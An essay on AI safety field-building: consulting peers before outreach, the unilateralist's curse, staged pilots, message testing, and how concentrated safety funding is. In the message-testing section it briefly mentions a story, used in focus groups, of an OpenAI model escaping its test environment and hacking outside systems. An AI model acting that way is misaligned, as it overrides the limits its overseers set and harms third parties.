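In June 2022 a LessWrong user called P. posted a draft email to Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles. The email asked whether Tao had considered working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Members of the forum had discussed recruiting him several times, but P. knew of nobody who had tried. Yudkowsky had written that his institute would "absolutely pay him" if Tao showed up, but that advisers always said money wouldn't get people of Tao's calibre to work on problems that didn't interest them. P. thought an email took little enough effort to be worth trying anyway, and gave readers until 23 June to argue against sending it.

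The post said readers could help by reporting the results of earlier attempts, arguing that the email would do harm, improving the wording, or saying on what terms their organisation would hire Tao. Anyone better connected could offer to write instead. The worst realistic outcome P. could think of was something like Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, which warned about atomic bombs and helped start the American effort to build them. P. also asked readers not to write to Tao without telling the others, because his attention was "a limited resource".

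The email would go out unless someone persuaded P. that there was a good reason not to send it, so silence counted as consent.

Adam Zerner, a commenter, argued that the more often people write to Tao about alignment, the less likely he is to respond well. Other mathematicians may also hear about the emails and lose patience before anyone contacts them. In that case, the downside of an email is much larger than the time spent writing it. In another LessWrong discussion of the same idea, a commenter observed that the number of people who decide to write will grow with the community. If one member in a hundred writes, a community of a thousand sends Tao ten emails and a community of ten thousand sends him a hundred. He could reasonably conclude that he was hearing from an echo chamber.

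The damage here grows with each email, and it could happen even if every sender were right that one email was worth sending. In the unilateralist's curse, by contrast, one person's action is enough to do all the damage. The argument is therefore a better reason to tell others about your plans than to defer to their opinion of them.

Not everyone accepted it. A participant in the other discussion expected a secretary to filter out most such emails and thought a few would be only mildly annoying. Another suspected that people become more open to an idea when more people tell them about it. Nobody on either side had evidence, and nobody who replied to P. said they had approached a mathematician of Tao's standing.

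Most of the criticism was about the draft itself. One commenter, TekhneMakre, thanked P. for posting it first but found it pushy, arguing that Tao had no reason to trust a stranger's opinion of what was urgent and should be given technical arguments, not introductory reading. TekhneMakre expected the email to do mild harm if Tao read it as it stood. A commenter with a background in mathematics said that Tao's blog attracts cranks who tell him how to spend his time, that he would probably see the email as another such message, and that another professor should write to him instead. A third commenter worried less about this email than about the precedent, since phone calls and unannounced visits might follow. One reader, replying to Zerner's suggestions for a more careful approach, warned that many passionate people do nothing because they assume someone has already considered their idea and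 rejected it.

Somebody also suggested the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which a commenter said was the team to ask about outreach to politicians or famous people. P. wrote to the team. According to a subsequent edit to the post, "someone with much better chances of success" would soon try to contact Tao, and the priority was now to approach Hassabis and find other people as talented as Tao. A reader later noted that nobody had reported any results and asked for news, but got no answer.

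This worked fairly well as consultation. It turned up a fact that P. couldn't have discovered alone, and that fact changed the plan more than anyone's disapproval did. But the answer to the public question was given privately, so readers never learned who the better-placed person was, whether that person wrote, or what Tao said.

The next person to have the idea therefore had little information to work from. A year later, another LessWrong post, *Terry Tao is hosting an AI to Assist Mathematical Reasoning workshop*, suggested approaching Tao at the event and warned that "a half-baked attempt" might put him off the field. One reply asked why people were so obsessed with him.

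Tao has since spoken publicly about AI. Bumiller, in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*, describes his alarm this autumn at what AI is doing to mathematics. In September, he and 24 other Fields medallists declared that AI companies' aims were fundamentally misaligned with those of mathematicians, according to Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*. Tao regretted that there had been no time for longer consultation but thought the matter too urgent to wait. None of this has any known connection to the forum's plans to recruit him.

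### Sixteen months of asking

In *Recruit the World's best for AGI Alignment*, Colbourn (2023) describes a much longer consultation about a more ambitious version of the same idea. He wanted to offer Fields medallists, Nobel laureates and others of that rank a prestigious fellowship to work on alignment, paying perhaps $5 million for a year. He began the proposal in November 2021 and revised it for a year in discussions with people in the field. He had raised the idea in forum comments and group chats, but was careful about sharing it too widely. He feared that if the offer came from "a lone crypto millionaire", the recipients might dismiss him as a crackpot and think less of the whole field.

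Colbourn was about to publish the proposal when FTX collapsed, and it seemed a bad time to propose spending so much money. He published it in March 2023, after he had "exhausted many lines of private inquiry". Nobody was willing to run the fellowship, and nobody had a similar plan. By then ChatGPT and GPT-4 had convinced him that it was too late for the fellowship to be the best option, and that a worldwide halt to advanced AI development was more urgent.

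It's hard to say how much harm the caution did. The fellowship needed a prestigious host, and Colbourn couldn't have secured one by being bolder. He also had to answer a serious objection from Yudkowsky, who argued that people who had shown their genius in fields with quick, clear feedback might not do well in alignment, where neither they nor their funders could tell good work from bad. But a possible host outside Colbourn's circle could easily not have heard of the idea until it was too late.

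The same document describes an approach that succeeded with much less preparation. Early in 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he would need an irresistible technical problem before he devoted time to alignment. Commenters on his blog asked him "point-blank" what it would take. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, followed up with a serious offer, and Aaronson agreed to work on alignment there for a year. Colbourn thinks this was apparently all it took, and he doesn't mention the commenters consulting anyone first.

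Aaronson was unusually easy to approach because he had known the arguments for years, and one success is weak evidence of how often blunt questions work. But the example does limit the argument about goodwill. A question in a blog's comments uses up much less goodwill than a letter to someone like Tao, who has published a list of the kinds of email requests he declines.

### Advice to founders and to advocates for digital minds

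People who start AI safety projects receive conflicting advice. *Two skillsets you need to launch an impactful AI Safety project*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, lists never getting started as the first failure. It argues that many things that obviously should be done in AI safety aren't being done, and that people hold back because they wrongly assume somebody is already doing them. The post is the first in a series that will encourage readers to lean towards action, but it warns that this can be "a really bad idea" because of the unilateralist's curse, which it leaves for the final post to discuss. The second post, *Startup lessons for AI Safety*, tells founders to try things, improve them repeatedly and change direction when necessary.

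The first post also gives a reason for seeking criticism that is unrelated to the curse. Someone desperate not to contribute to a catastrophe may be too frightened of the possibility to examine it honestly, and so decide in advance that her work is good. An outsider has less at stake and can look at the project more calmly. The post drew on about thirty conversations with experts and peers.

*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk*, a later post in the series co-written by Luc Brinkman, who runs Lens Academy, says that experienced people often don't know whether their own work helps. According to the post, Jesse Clifton stepped down as head of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025 partly because of such doubts. But experts can often give specific reasons why a particular project is unlikely to do much good, so an organiser will probably learn more by asking them what could go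 wrong than by asking whether her project is a good idea. Praise is less informative because, as the post warns, all of a founder's friends can think she is succeeding while she makes things worse.

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* extends the norm to campaigns on behalf of AI systems. It gives an example of ten organisations that are each 90% reliable. In one version, the only organisation that favours acting too early consults the other nine, learns that they all expect harm and why, and drops its plan.

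The essay also gives separate figures for criticism from inside and outside an organisation. Internal review alone cuts each one's error rate from 10% to 7%, which raises the chance that all ten hold back from 35% to 48%. Criticism from other organisations accounts for the rest of the rise to 74%, about two-thirds of the total gain. The essay assumes these error rates for illustration. It also assumes that the ten make their mistakes independently, which is less likely once they start discussing the plan.

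Finding a single supporter provides only partial protection. Some of the actions the essay considers need two organisations to start them. With the same ten organisations, the chance that at least two wrongly favour such an action is 26%, compared with 65% for at least one. An organiser who keeps asking until one person agrees has reduced the danger, but she shouldn't take that agreement as the opinion of the field.

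*Two skillsets*, from the founders' series, suggests that if nobody has started an obvious project, people may simply have assumed it already existed. The digital minds essay says to consider whether others rejected it as harmful. Either may be true in a given case, and an organiser can often find out which by asking a few people who would have heard of earlier attempts, without giving any of them a say in her decision.

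When consultation reveals a real disagreement about strategy, the essay suggests bargaining. Suppose one group wants to start an AI rights movement and another wants to lobby Congress, and each thinks the other's plan would spoil its own. If both would rather see a slow, technical approach than have the two campaigns run at once, they can agree to drop both campaigns without either group admitting that its judgement was wrong.

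### How consultation fails

One danger is that the advisers all think alike. In a forum discussion about finding experts to guide field-building, an organiser proposed surveying people who had published a paper on AI safety, received funding for such work or worked at an organisation in the field. Another participant objected that some of these experts might be making the situation worse. These criteria also mean that most of the advice comes from people the field has already accepted, whereas the commenter who told P. about the cranks on Tao's blog was posting on the forum for the first time. Defenders of consultation can reply that even advisers who share an outlook know useful facts, such as who is already talking to whom. This is a good answer when an organiser wants information, but a poor one when she wants an independent judgement.

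Another problem is that people refuse without giving reasons. P. mentions in a footnote that a link was removed because somebody said it was a bad idea, but not why. A newcomer who gets this kind of answer can't fix what's wrong or tell whether the objection is serious or a matter of taste. Defenders can point out that some reasons are confidential, and that an experienced person's unease may be justified before she can explain it. TekhneMakre, who had "a bit of a sinking feeling" about the email to Tao, doubted that a list of concrete objections would capture all of it, but gave one anyway. The list was much more useful than the feeling alone would have been. Even someone who has to keep a secret can usually say what kind of concern she has. P. never publicly named the person who was going to contact Tao, but readers could understand the change of plan just from knowing there was such a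 person.

Newcomers also have trouble finding the right person to ask. An 80,000 Hours career review on the EA Forum says that field-building has "few obvious entry points". Even regular forum users can be unsure whom to consult. When someone recommended the community health team to P., another commenter asked why that team, and P. wondered whether its name was misleading. Defenders can answer that anyone may post on the forum, and that P., who gave only an initial, received long, careful replies from strangers. Posting there helps people who know the forum exists, write English well and don't mind public criticism. For everyone else, organisations that want to be consulted could publish a contact address, the kinds of questions they answer and their usual reply time.

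The last problem is that a cautious organiser may take silence for a polite no. Silence is some evidence against a project, but much weaker evidence than an explicit objection. The organiser discussed earlier starts with a 90% chance that her project is good. If people who dislike a project answer, say, 35% of the time and people who like it answer 70% of the time, one unanswered email lowers that chance to about 83%. An explicit objection would lower it to 50%.

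Defenders can fairly say that busy people can't answer everyone, and that a lack of interest is evidence about demand. An organiser can allow for both by setting a date, as P. did, after which she will go ahead unless she hears a good reason not to. This works only for projects she can carry out alone. Colbourn needed an institution to run his fellowship, so a deadline would not have let him go ahead.

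## Staged pilots and reversible steps

An organiser who has asked her peers and still can't tell whether her project is a good idea may be able to find out with a staged pilot, which means trying a small part of the project before committing to the rest. Someone who hopes to teach three hundred civil servants about AI risk could start with twelve, ask them a month later what they had used, and wait for their answers before hiring anyone. This tests the project only if their answers could change her decision to hire.

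### Option value and the cost of going back

The usual argument for pilots starts from *option value*. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (Schubert and Garfinkel, 2017) defines this as the expected value of having a choice available. Its example is a taxpayer who may never visit Sequoia National Park but has reason to help pay for its upkeep because she might want to go one day. The idea comes from finance and, according to the EA Forum's *Option value*, matters when costs and benefits are uncertain, people can learn more about them over time, and the decision can wait.

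Schubert and Garfinkel define the *reversibility* of a step as the inverse of the direct cost of undoing it. A small movement can decide to grow at any time, but a large one can hardly shrink without serious damage, so staying small keeps both options open. They add that a movement with repeated chances to take a hard-to-reverse step will almost certainly take it eventually, provided the probability never falls below some positive minimum. For example, a 5% chance each year becomes a 64% chance over twenty years.

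80,000 Hours also warns against growing too fast. An organisation that has doubled its staff can shrink back only by firing people, and the new staff need training and management, which are often scarce. 80,000 Hours thinks people tend to overrate growth because its benefits are easier to see than its costs.

Waiting still has drawbacks. MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, complains that people often treat reversibility as all or nothing. If a campaigner gets politicians interested in an issue and later regrets it, their interest may fade once she stops, or they might have discovered the issue a year later anyway. Delay also gives new recruits less time to work on the problem, and a chance to influence a law may not come back. Waiting helps only if the organiser will know more later or circumstances will improve. Schubert and Garfinkel agree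 that being able to reverse a decision is no use to someone who can't learn whether it was a mistake.

### A pilot in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that a project is equally likely to be worth +10 or −15 to the world. A full launch is worth −2.5 on average, so an organiser who has to decide now should drop it.

Now suppose she can run a pilot that costs 0.5 and gives the right answer 80% of the time, and she launches only if the answer is favourable. The project is good half the time, and she launches it in 80% of those cases, which contributes +4. It is bad the other half, and she launches it by mistake in 20% of those cases, which contributes −1.5. Subtracting the cost of the pilot leaves an expected value of +2. The expected value is higher because she now has a good chance of stopping a bad project before launch, even though the project itself is no better.

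This assumes that the pilot is harmless. Suppose instead that when the project is bad, the pilot alone does a share *f* of the total harm, and a full launch does the rest. If the pilot gives the right answer with probability *q*, the whole plan is worth:

½ × *q* × 10 − ½ × (1 − *q*) × 15 − ½ × *q* × *f* × 15 − 0.5

The third term, which is new, is the harm that bad projects do during their pilots, before the organiser correctly stops them.

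| Share of the harm the pilot does | Right 70% of the time | Right 80% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.8 | +2.0 | +3.3 |
| 10% | +0.2 | +1.4 | +2.6 |
| 30% | −0.8 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| 40% | −1.4 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

At 80% accuracy, the plan stops being worthwhile when the pilot does a third of the harm a full launch would do. If the pilot does more than three-quarters of that harm, piloting is worse than launching outright, because the organiser suffers most of the damage and still abandons one good project in five.

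Delay can also cancel the benefit of a pilot. If waiting for its results halves what a good project achieves but doesn't change the harm a bad one does, the harmless pilot that was worth +2 is worth 0.

Not every project needs a pilot. If the organiser is already 90% sure that her project is good, launching it immediately is worth +7.5, while piloting it first is worth +6.4. Even after an unfavourable result, the project would still be 69% likely to be good and worth launching, so the pilot couldn't change a sensible decision. A funder who demands a pilot from everyone will therefore waste the time of the organisers whose projects are most likely to be good.

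### When the first meeting is already the launch

The harm a pilot does depends partly on how much of the audience it reaches. A confusing talk to twelve students leaves thousands of others with no opinion of the speaker. If a country has one minister responsible for AI, a confusing first meeting with her may leave no one else to approach. The same applies to the plan to email Terence Tao. He would form his first impression from even a short, polite email, though it looks like a pilot because it takes almost no effort to send.

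First impressions can also spread. 80,000 Hours points out that journalists often draw on earlier coverage, so one bad article may shape the next several. It also imagines a founder who visits every millionaire who might fund her before she has thought through the objections to her idea. They turn her down, and are then less willing to meet anyone with a similar proposal. She might describe those visits as testing the market, but they would make it harder for later founders to raise money.

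An organiser can run a safer pilot by using a stand-in. She can present her case to a retired official before meeting the minister, or show her draft to a mathematician she knows before writing to Tao. Stand-ins are less informative but can still be the better choice. In the table, a rehearsal that is right 70% of the time and does 5% of the harm is worth about +0.5, whereas a real first meeting that is right 80% of the time and does 40% of the harm is worth −0.4.

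Contact with powerful people isn't always so delicate. Ministers change jobs, a junior official may forget a dull meeting within a week, and MichaelA's point about fading interest applies to bad impressions too. Answering a reporter's factual question doesn't require months of rehearsal. A bad impression is most dangerous when the person is hard to replace, will remember the meeting and talks to others in similar positions.

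### From 97 interviews to a closed programme

The best-documented trial of outreach to AI researchers began as a study of their opinions. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then at Stanford, interviewed 97 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to two large machine-learning conferences and found the other five through recommendations. Gates presented arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous and asked what the researchers thought.

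Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Gates reports in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new at work. Strangely, none of that 15% had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview.

These are encouraging results for an hour's conversation, but there was no comparison group, and the interviewees were paid volunteers describing their own reactions. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, which probably made it less likely to annoy people, but the reply rate therefore isn't evidence of how they would respond to an invitation that did. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT, so what those researchers had heard about AI risk is a poor guide to what researchers know now.

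The study was more useful for deciding how to approach people. Interviewees wanted concrete problems close to their own research, not general philosophy. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a related finding from Gates that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material by other machine-learning researchers. Gates planned to contact more people in reinforcement learning and fewer in computer vision, but warned that the comparisons between subfields were too chaotic to trust. *AI Risk Discussions website* describes a site Gates and colleagues also built, which people could forward to technical researchers.

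Gates then founded Arkose, a nonprofit that offered similar conversations, and later handed it to Victoria Brook. Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose spoke to 311 machine-learning professionals, for 37 minutes on average. Staff explained the risks, suggested research directions that suited each person's expertise, and pointed out jobs and grants. They found many of these people by emailing 200 to 500 researchers a week, of whom 2.3% responded.

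About half of the people who had a call with Arkose filled in a form straight afterwards, and 78% of those, or about 41% of everyone who had a call, said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. The true figure may well be higher, since some people who skipped the form probably benefited, but "accelerated" could mean anything from reading a paper sooner to changing jobs. Arkose also sent a form after six months and said that people reported a variety of concrete steps, but it kept the details of individual successes private.

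The larger gap is that Arkose's survey, however favorable, can't show whether its emails put researchers off. It covered people who had accepted a call, but about 98% of those emailed didn't respond, and anyone the email annoyed would be among them. Most of the people who didn't respond probably just deleted it.

Arkose asked for $200,000, which with its remaining funds would pay for another year and 300 to 800 more calls. That is roughly $250 to $670 a call, excluding its remaining funds. Several funders said Arkose was close to their bar but did not meet it. It also tried small donors, and one person on its fundraising page offered $8,000 if it got near its target. Arkose closed soon afterwards. When asked why funders had said no despite the survey results, a staff member replied that the funders had given very little feedback, and often none, and guessed that they feared putting senior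 researchers off.

### Testing the words first

Testing a message on paid participants is about the safest pilot in outreach, because a bad message reaches only a few hundred people, who soon forget it. In the cheapest example, a project for a BlueDot course, Noah Wilson had 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about catastrophic AI risk. The first twenty were friends and family, and he recruited the other eighty online for $125.71. After reading for about three minutes, 79% said they were more concerned than before.

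Wilson's conclusion that public opinion about AI risk is highly tractable is too strong. He had no control group that read an unrelated text, and he asked people directly how the text had changed their concern, which encourages them to give the answer they think he wants. The differences between the four texts were small enough to be due to chance. But he learned from the trial what a better one would need, chiefly more participants. He planned larger studies, but then worked on in-person workshops for the public instead.

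Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about human extinction came last. They concluded that campaigners should start with everyday harms. The method is good at ranking messages, but it can't show whether even the top-ranked message would lead anyone to act.

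A British trial went further by giving participants a real petition to sign. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes how the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI in March 2026. Over a quarter of them signed the petition. On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. Extinction came last in both studies. Their results for jobs differ, perhaps because of the country or the method, but also because the American study included no environmental theme. Testing can identify only the best of the messages an organiser thought to include.

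Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a message test run in stages. The firm played scripts to conservative and liberal focus groups, who turned a dial to show their reactions. In July, warnings from the heads of AI companies were fairly effective at convincing liberals, but not conservatives, that AI could be catastrophic. Before the second round in August, the firm replaced those warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Reactions improved considerably. The firm attributes most of the improvement to the new story, which few participants had heard before. But it had also replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber and acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction, and its memo gives no sample size.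 Whichever change caused the improvement, the first round kept a client from taking the weaker script to the public.

People can misjudge which messages will motivate them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a project in which people said that gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them most. When Shreedhar and her colleagues tried the messages on 350,000 people, urgent ones that told them what to do worked better. If AI outreach is similar, an organiser who relies on focus groups could choose the wrong message.

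### Evidence instead of permission

Supporters can say that pilots let a newcomer show that her course worked instead of having to persuade a senior person that it will. This is largely right for small projects. Wilson, for example, needed $125.71 and some patient relatives, but no approval from anyone in the field.

However, outreach gives slow and noisy feedback. Suppose 15% of researchers do something new at work after a conversation about AI risk, as Gates found, and 5% would have done so anyway. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, an organiser would need about 140 people who had the conversation and 140 who didn't. That is nearly as many people as Arkose reached in eighteen months, and the organiser would then have to wait another six months for the follow-up. Few new projects can spend two years on testing, and in AI the answer might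 be out of date by then.

Rare harms are even harder to detect. If an approach badly offends one senior researcher in fifty, a pilot with twenty of them has a two-in-three chance of badly offending none. With 97 conversations, the chance is still 14%.

Some early signs are informative, though. Gates found that people who said at the end of the interview that they had changed their minds were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people). Nobody who said they had not changed their minds reported doing anything new at work. An organiser can also learn quickly whether people come back for the second class, understand the material or stop answering her emails. So a pilot can reveal a badly run project within weeks, but it will rarely show whether a well-run one was a good idea. For that she still has to rely on judgement, including that of the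 peers she consulted.

The other objection is that whoever pays for the next stage still decides whether it happens. Arkose had far more evidence than most new projects and closed anyway. The funders may have been right, since the evidence didn't cover the harm they perhaps feared most, but they didn't explain what would have satisfied them. Better evidence also costs money. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* puts the group's income over twelve months at around $240,000 for all its work, and an organiser without similar funding is more likely to produce something like Wilson's survey. She can reduce this problem by asking a funder, before she starts, which result would justify a larger grant and which would rule it out. The funder may refuse to say, but it's better to learn that before running the pilot.

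## Coordination by funders, and the objection that it concentrates control

Arkose had to close after several funders declined to support it, although nobody ordered it to. Funders do much of their coordinating through funding decisions, because these determine much of the work that gets done.

### How funders steer the field

Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes how Coefficient Giving's AI teams work. They fund proposals from outsiders, often after a grantmaker has suggested changes, and renew earlier grants, with much larger sums for the groups that have done best. They also create organisations by deciding what the field lacks, headhunting a founder and helping them start quickly. Muehlhauser's examples of gaps include a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialist auditors. Coefficient has moved towards creating organisations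 because it didn't receive good applications for this kind of work, and it closed one of its calls for proposals to free up staff.

In a request for proposals, a funder publicly describes the work it wants to pay for. Coefficient Giving issued one for technical safety research in early 2025, with a list of priority topics. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), this helped raise its giving in that area from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Researchers who wanted some of that money had a good reason to work on a listed topic. Project Tailwind, which Coefficient launched in September 2026, similarly lists organisations that it would like founders to start, and offers them from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

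Funders also exchange introductions and opinions. BlueDot offers to introduce founders it supports to Coefficient and Longview. Coefficient draws up lists of recommended grants for people who give at least $250,000 a year, and by October 2025 it was advising more than 20 significant donors to AI safety, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). In 2026 the company that administers the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposals whose balance of benefit and harm was disputed.

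Some grants come with conditions. Coefficient has occasionally matched other donors' money one to one, to encourage grantees to find more donors. SFF's administrators say they don't want to work with people who advocate violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. In October 2026 SFF withdrew a grant recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth because of public statements it found objectionable, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*.

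Most of this coordination is useful. Funders who share information are less likely to pay for the same course twice, and a grantmaker who has followed hundreds of projects may know things about a founder that aren't in her application. But funders can share news of a rejection through the same channels they use to make introductions.

### How a refusal becomes a soft veto

A funder can have the same informal veto, or soft veto, as a peer whose goodwill an organiser needs. Suppose a founder applies to the largest funder, which declines without explaining why. She then tries several smaller funders. They know the largest one has more staff and experience, so they assume it had a good reason and decline too. Two people who had agreed to join her keep their current jobs because the project has no money. The largest funder's judgement has decided the outcome for everyone, even though nobody forbade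 the project.

The earlier model of the unilateralist's curse can show how much the copying matters. Suppose any of five funders could pay for the whole project, and each misjudges a project 16% of the time, whether it is good (V = +1) or harmful (V = −1). The founder goes to one of them first.

| If the first funder declines, each of the other four | A good project gets no money | A harmful project gets money |
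|---|---|---|
| Judges for itself | under 0.1% | 58% |
| Copies the refusal half the time | 2% | 40% |
| Always copies the refusal | 16% | 16% |

If four of the five funders always copy the other's verdict, the five are no better than one. In the model, copying does keep the unilateralist's curse in check by preventing many harmful projects, but it is a crude way to do so. Acting on the average of all five estimates would again cut both kinds of mistake to about 1%. So funders gain much more by sharing their reasons than by sharing only their verdicts.

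Copying another funder's refusal is especially unwise when the refusal may have little to do with quality. Muehlhauser lists several reasons why a group that Coefficient thinks well of can still lack money. The group may be waiting in a queue, may have only recently needed more money, or may be looking for other donors. It may also be able to do some good with the money, but not enough to meet Coefficient's bar. Suppose that half of all proposals are good, and that a funder turns down 60% of them for reasons unrelated to merit and judges the rest with 90% accuracy. A refusal then lowers the chance that a project is good from 50% to 40%. Another funder who mistook the refusal for a judgement of merit would lower that chance to 10%.

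An advisory opinion can be mistaken for a veto. SFF's administrators now say that their panel of nine organisations has no decision-making power, and that earlier communications wrongly described it as able to approve or block grants. Their chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, admitted that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. Some applications that evaluators had recommended never went forward.

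One fairly well-documented soft veto stopped a project meant to make funding less concentrated. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong. He built Lightspeed Grants to help donors other than Jaan Tallinn distribute money, and asked Open Philanthropy to cover the development costs. According to Habryka, Open Philanthropy kept him waiting for six months and then said it would pay only for LessWrong. Conversations with its staff over several years had already given him the impression that they considered such work a waste of time. He stopped working on Lightspeed, largely because of the lost funding.

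This is mainly Habryka's account, and he conceded that Open Philanthropy could reasonably have thought Tallinn was in a better position to pay. But in a public exchange in 2024, Dustin Moskovitz said he regretted the lost time and accepted a good deal of responsibility for it. In July 2026 Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, which also helps several donors distribute money together. It expects to grant about $45 million in its first round, and Moskovitz was due to provide about $5 million of this. The refusal probably delayed the idea by about three years.

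Nobody seems to have measured how often funders copy each other's refusals, but they don't always do so. Muehlhauser, for example, says he has private information that makes him pessimistic about some groups that SFF supports.

### How concentrated the money is

Estimates of Coefficient's share of AI safety funding run from about a third to 60% or more. They cover different years and count different things.

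The lowest figure comes from *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article, which says that Coefficient has directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, or 30% to 40% of all tracked funding. That total must be out of date, because Coefficient's public database lists $324 million from its main AI fund for 2025 alone. The article also gives $336 million as Coefficient's spending on all causes since 2011, but Coefficient directed more than $1 billion in 2025.

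*AI safety funder bulletin* lists the main philanthropic funders with their 2025 giving and, as of 1 November, their expected 2026 giving. Coefficient's shares are much higher when calculated as a fraction of the total for all the listed funders.

| Period and what counts as Coefficient's AI giving | Amount | Share of listed giving |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, its main AI fund only | $324 million | 67% |
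| 2025, with its fund for global catastrophic risks added | $409 million | 72% |
| 2026, expected | $1 billion | 54% |
| 2025 and 2026 together | $1.4 billion | 58% |

These shares are approximate. The bulletin counts some money twice, for example when one funder gives through another, and it describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks generally, while Muehlhauser describes it as money for AI. The public database also leaves out large grants, including $160 million for an organisation called Resolution. The shares also depend on what counts as safety work. Coefficient gave $157 million in 2025 counting only technical research, but $351 million including security and field-building.

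The year matters because the field has grown quickly. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites estimates that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017, and that effective altruists spent about $40 million on it in 2019. FTX's collapse in 2022 ended grants of about $32 million a year. An average since 2017 therefore combines years with very different levels of funding.

The decline from 72% to 54% reflects growth among the other listed funders, which gave about $157 million in 2025 and expect to give about $850 million in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for $250 million of the 2026 total. This figure is particularly uncertain because it is estimated from plans the foundation announced in June, and the foundation still hasn't published a list of grants. Longview aims to give $200 million. The Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic expects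 to give up to $100 million, and so does Astralis, which pools money from donors in several countries and refuses money from major AI companies.

A common measure of concentration is the number of equal-sized funders that would make a field equally concentrated, which is one divided by the sum of the squares of the funders' shares. By this measure, AI safety had the equivalent of 1.9 funders in 2025 and 3.0 in 2026, so its funding has become less concentrated but is still very concentrated.

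Governments and companies add less to AI safety funding than their announcements suggest. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million from companies and philanthropies, and Nvidia has promised $250 million worth of computing over five years for British safety and security research. Counting all of the Alignment Project's money and one year of Nvidia's contribution would lower Coefficient's share of 2026 funding by about two percentage points. In the United States, two government agencies are offering universities grants of about $1.5 million each. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes an older fund of over $10 million, set up by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI with several philanthropists. That fund now seems to be winding down.

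None of these figures includes what AI companies pay their own safety researchers. If that spending equalled the listed funders' combined total, Coefficient's share would fall from 54% to 27%. The broader total is the right one for asking who pays for safety research, but it is little use to independent organisers, who can't apply for the money companies spend on their own staff.

She also can't apply for most of the philanthropic money from funders other than Coefficient. Of the $850 million expected from them, only about $142 million will come from funders that the bulletin marks as open to general applications, and Moskovitz personally supplies roughly $34 million of that through SFF and Lightcone Commons. The funders not marked as open mostly find grantees themselves. Coefficient does accept proposals from strangers for its advertised programmes, so an unknown organiser it turns down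 has fewer alternatives than its 54% share suggests.

### Does caution hand control to funders?

The critics' argument runs roughly like this:

1. A project that experienced people dispute needs somebody to back it.
2. Backing comes from people with money and standing.
3. There are few such people, and they are closely connected.
4. They don't answer to the people their decisions affect.
5. So the more cautious the field becomes, the more control it gives them.

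How much a project needs backing depends on what it costs. Wilson's survey and P.'s email needed almost no money. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,200 each, so a newcomer with a cheap idea can often get it funded. But a campaign with five full-time staff can't run on $7,200, and the people it wants to hire may ask why the usual funders aren't interested.

Funders with more money usually have more standing, but in politics the biggest funder's support can be a handicap. Coefficient points out that right-of-centre groups benefit from having right-of-centre donors, and groups working on European policy from having European ones. Many of its grantees also want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. If a group limits every funder to half its budget and raises only $200,000 elsewhere, it can accept only $200,000 from Coefficient. Smaller funders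 therefore have some power over what the largest one can do.

The critics are right that the funders are few and closely connected. The bulletin's figures imply that the listed funders together have only about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety, over half of them at Coefficient. Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient, also provides 46% of the money in SFF's main 2026 round. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and sits on an advisory board at Schmidt Sciences, another funder. The head of the Transformative AI Fund also evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons.

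Still, some of these people disagree strongly, even though they know each other. In 2024, Habryka publicly told Moskovitz that the combined portfolio of Good Ventures (the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give) and Open Philanthropy was bad for the world. Two years later, Moskovitz was giving money through Habryka's platform, which would have been unlikely in a tightly closed circle.

Funders also don't have to answer to the people they affect. Rejected applicants usually can't appeal, and the public has no say in campaigns that might help or harm it. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* raises a more specific concern about Coefficient, which funds groups that evaluate AI companies. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in January 2025. The newsletter found no evidence that these ties have influenced any grant, but says that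 nothing would prevent it. Coefficient has since announced that it and Good Ventures will by default donate any shares they acquire in AI companies to a malaria charity, so that they have no financial stake in the policies they fund.

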